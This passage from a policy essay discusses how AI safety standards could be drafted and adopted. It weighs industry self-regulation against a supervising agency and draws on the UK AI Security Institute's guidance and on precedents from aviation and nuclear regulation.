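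Thomas also warns that an industry body left unsupervised has little reason to do more than write one set of rules that meets its legal obligations. He proposes a supervising agency that can demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's version is inadequate. The threat of an imposed rule works only if the agency has staff who could write it.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the UK AI Security Institute's view of the practices that developers most urgently need. The institute wants to develop these practices with industry, and says they could later inform formal standards. It isn't seeking to impose requirements, but it is a public body, and it chose which subjects to cover.

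An AI standards body could go further by dividing the work as ICAO did with collision warnings. Governments would write a short requirement and set the deadline, developers would propose a method, and a safety institute would try to break the method before anyone adopted it. The body could also ask for two competing drafts, one from a developer outside SAFA. It should cite a specific edition of any standard it adopts.

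Drafting standards would probably still give industry more influence in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. Eurocontrol's specialists could help rewrite the collision-avoidance software, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's engineers can attach conditions to a pressure vessel code. The UK institute could similarly revise or attach conditions to a test of cyberattack skills, but hardly anyone outside the developers could redraft a rule on when to stop a training run.

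Political attention makes an industry draft harder to adopt in AI than in aviation. Few people outside aviation have heard of DO-185B, whereas SAFA had prominent opponents before it had a chief executive. China would also be reluctant to accept a text by three American companies as an international standard. But opponents who lack frontier expertise can only reject a draft, not write a replacement, so a standards body under pressure to act would have no alternative text.
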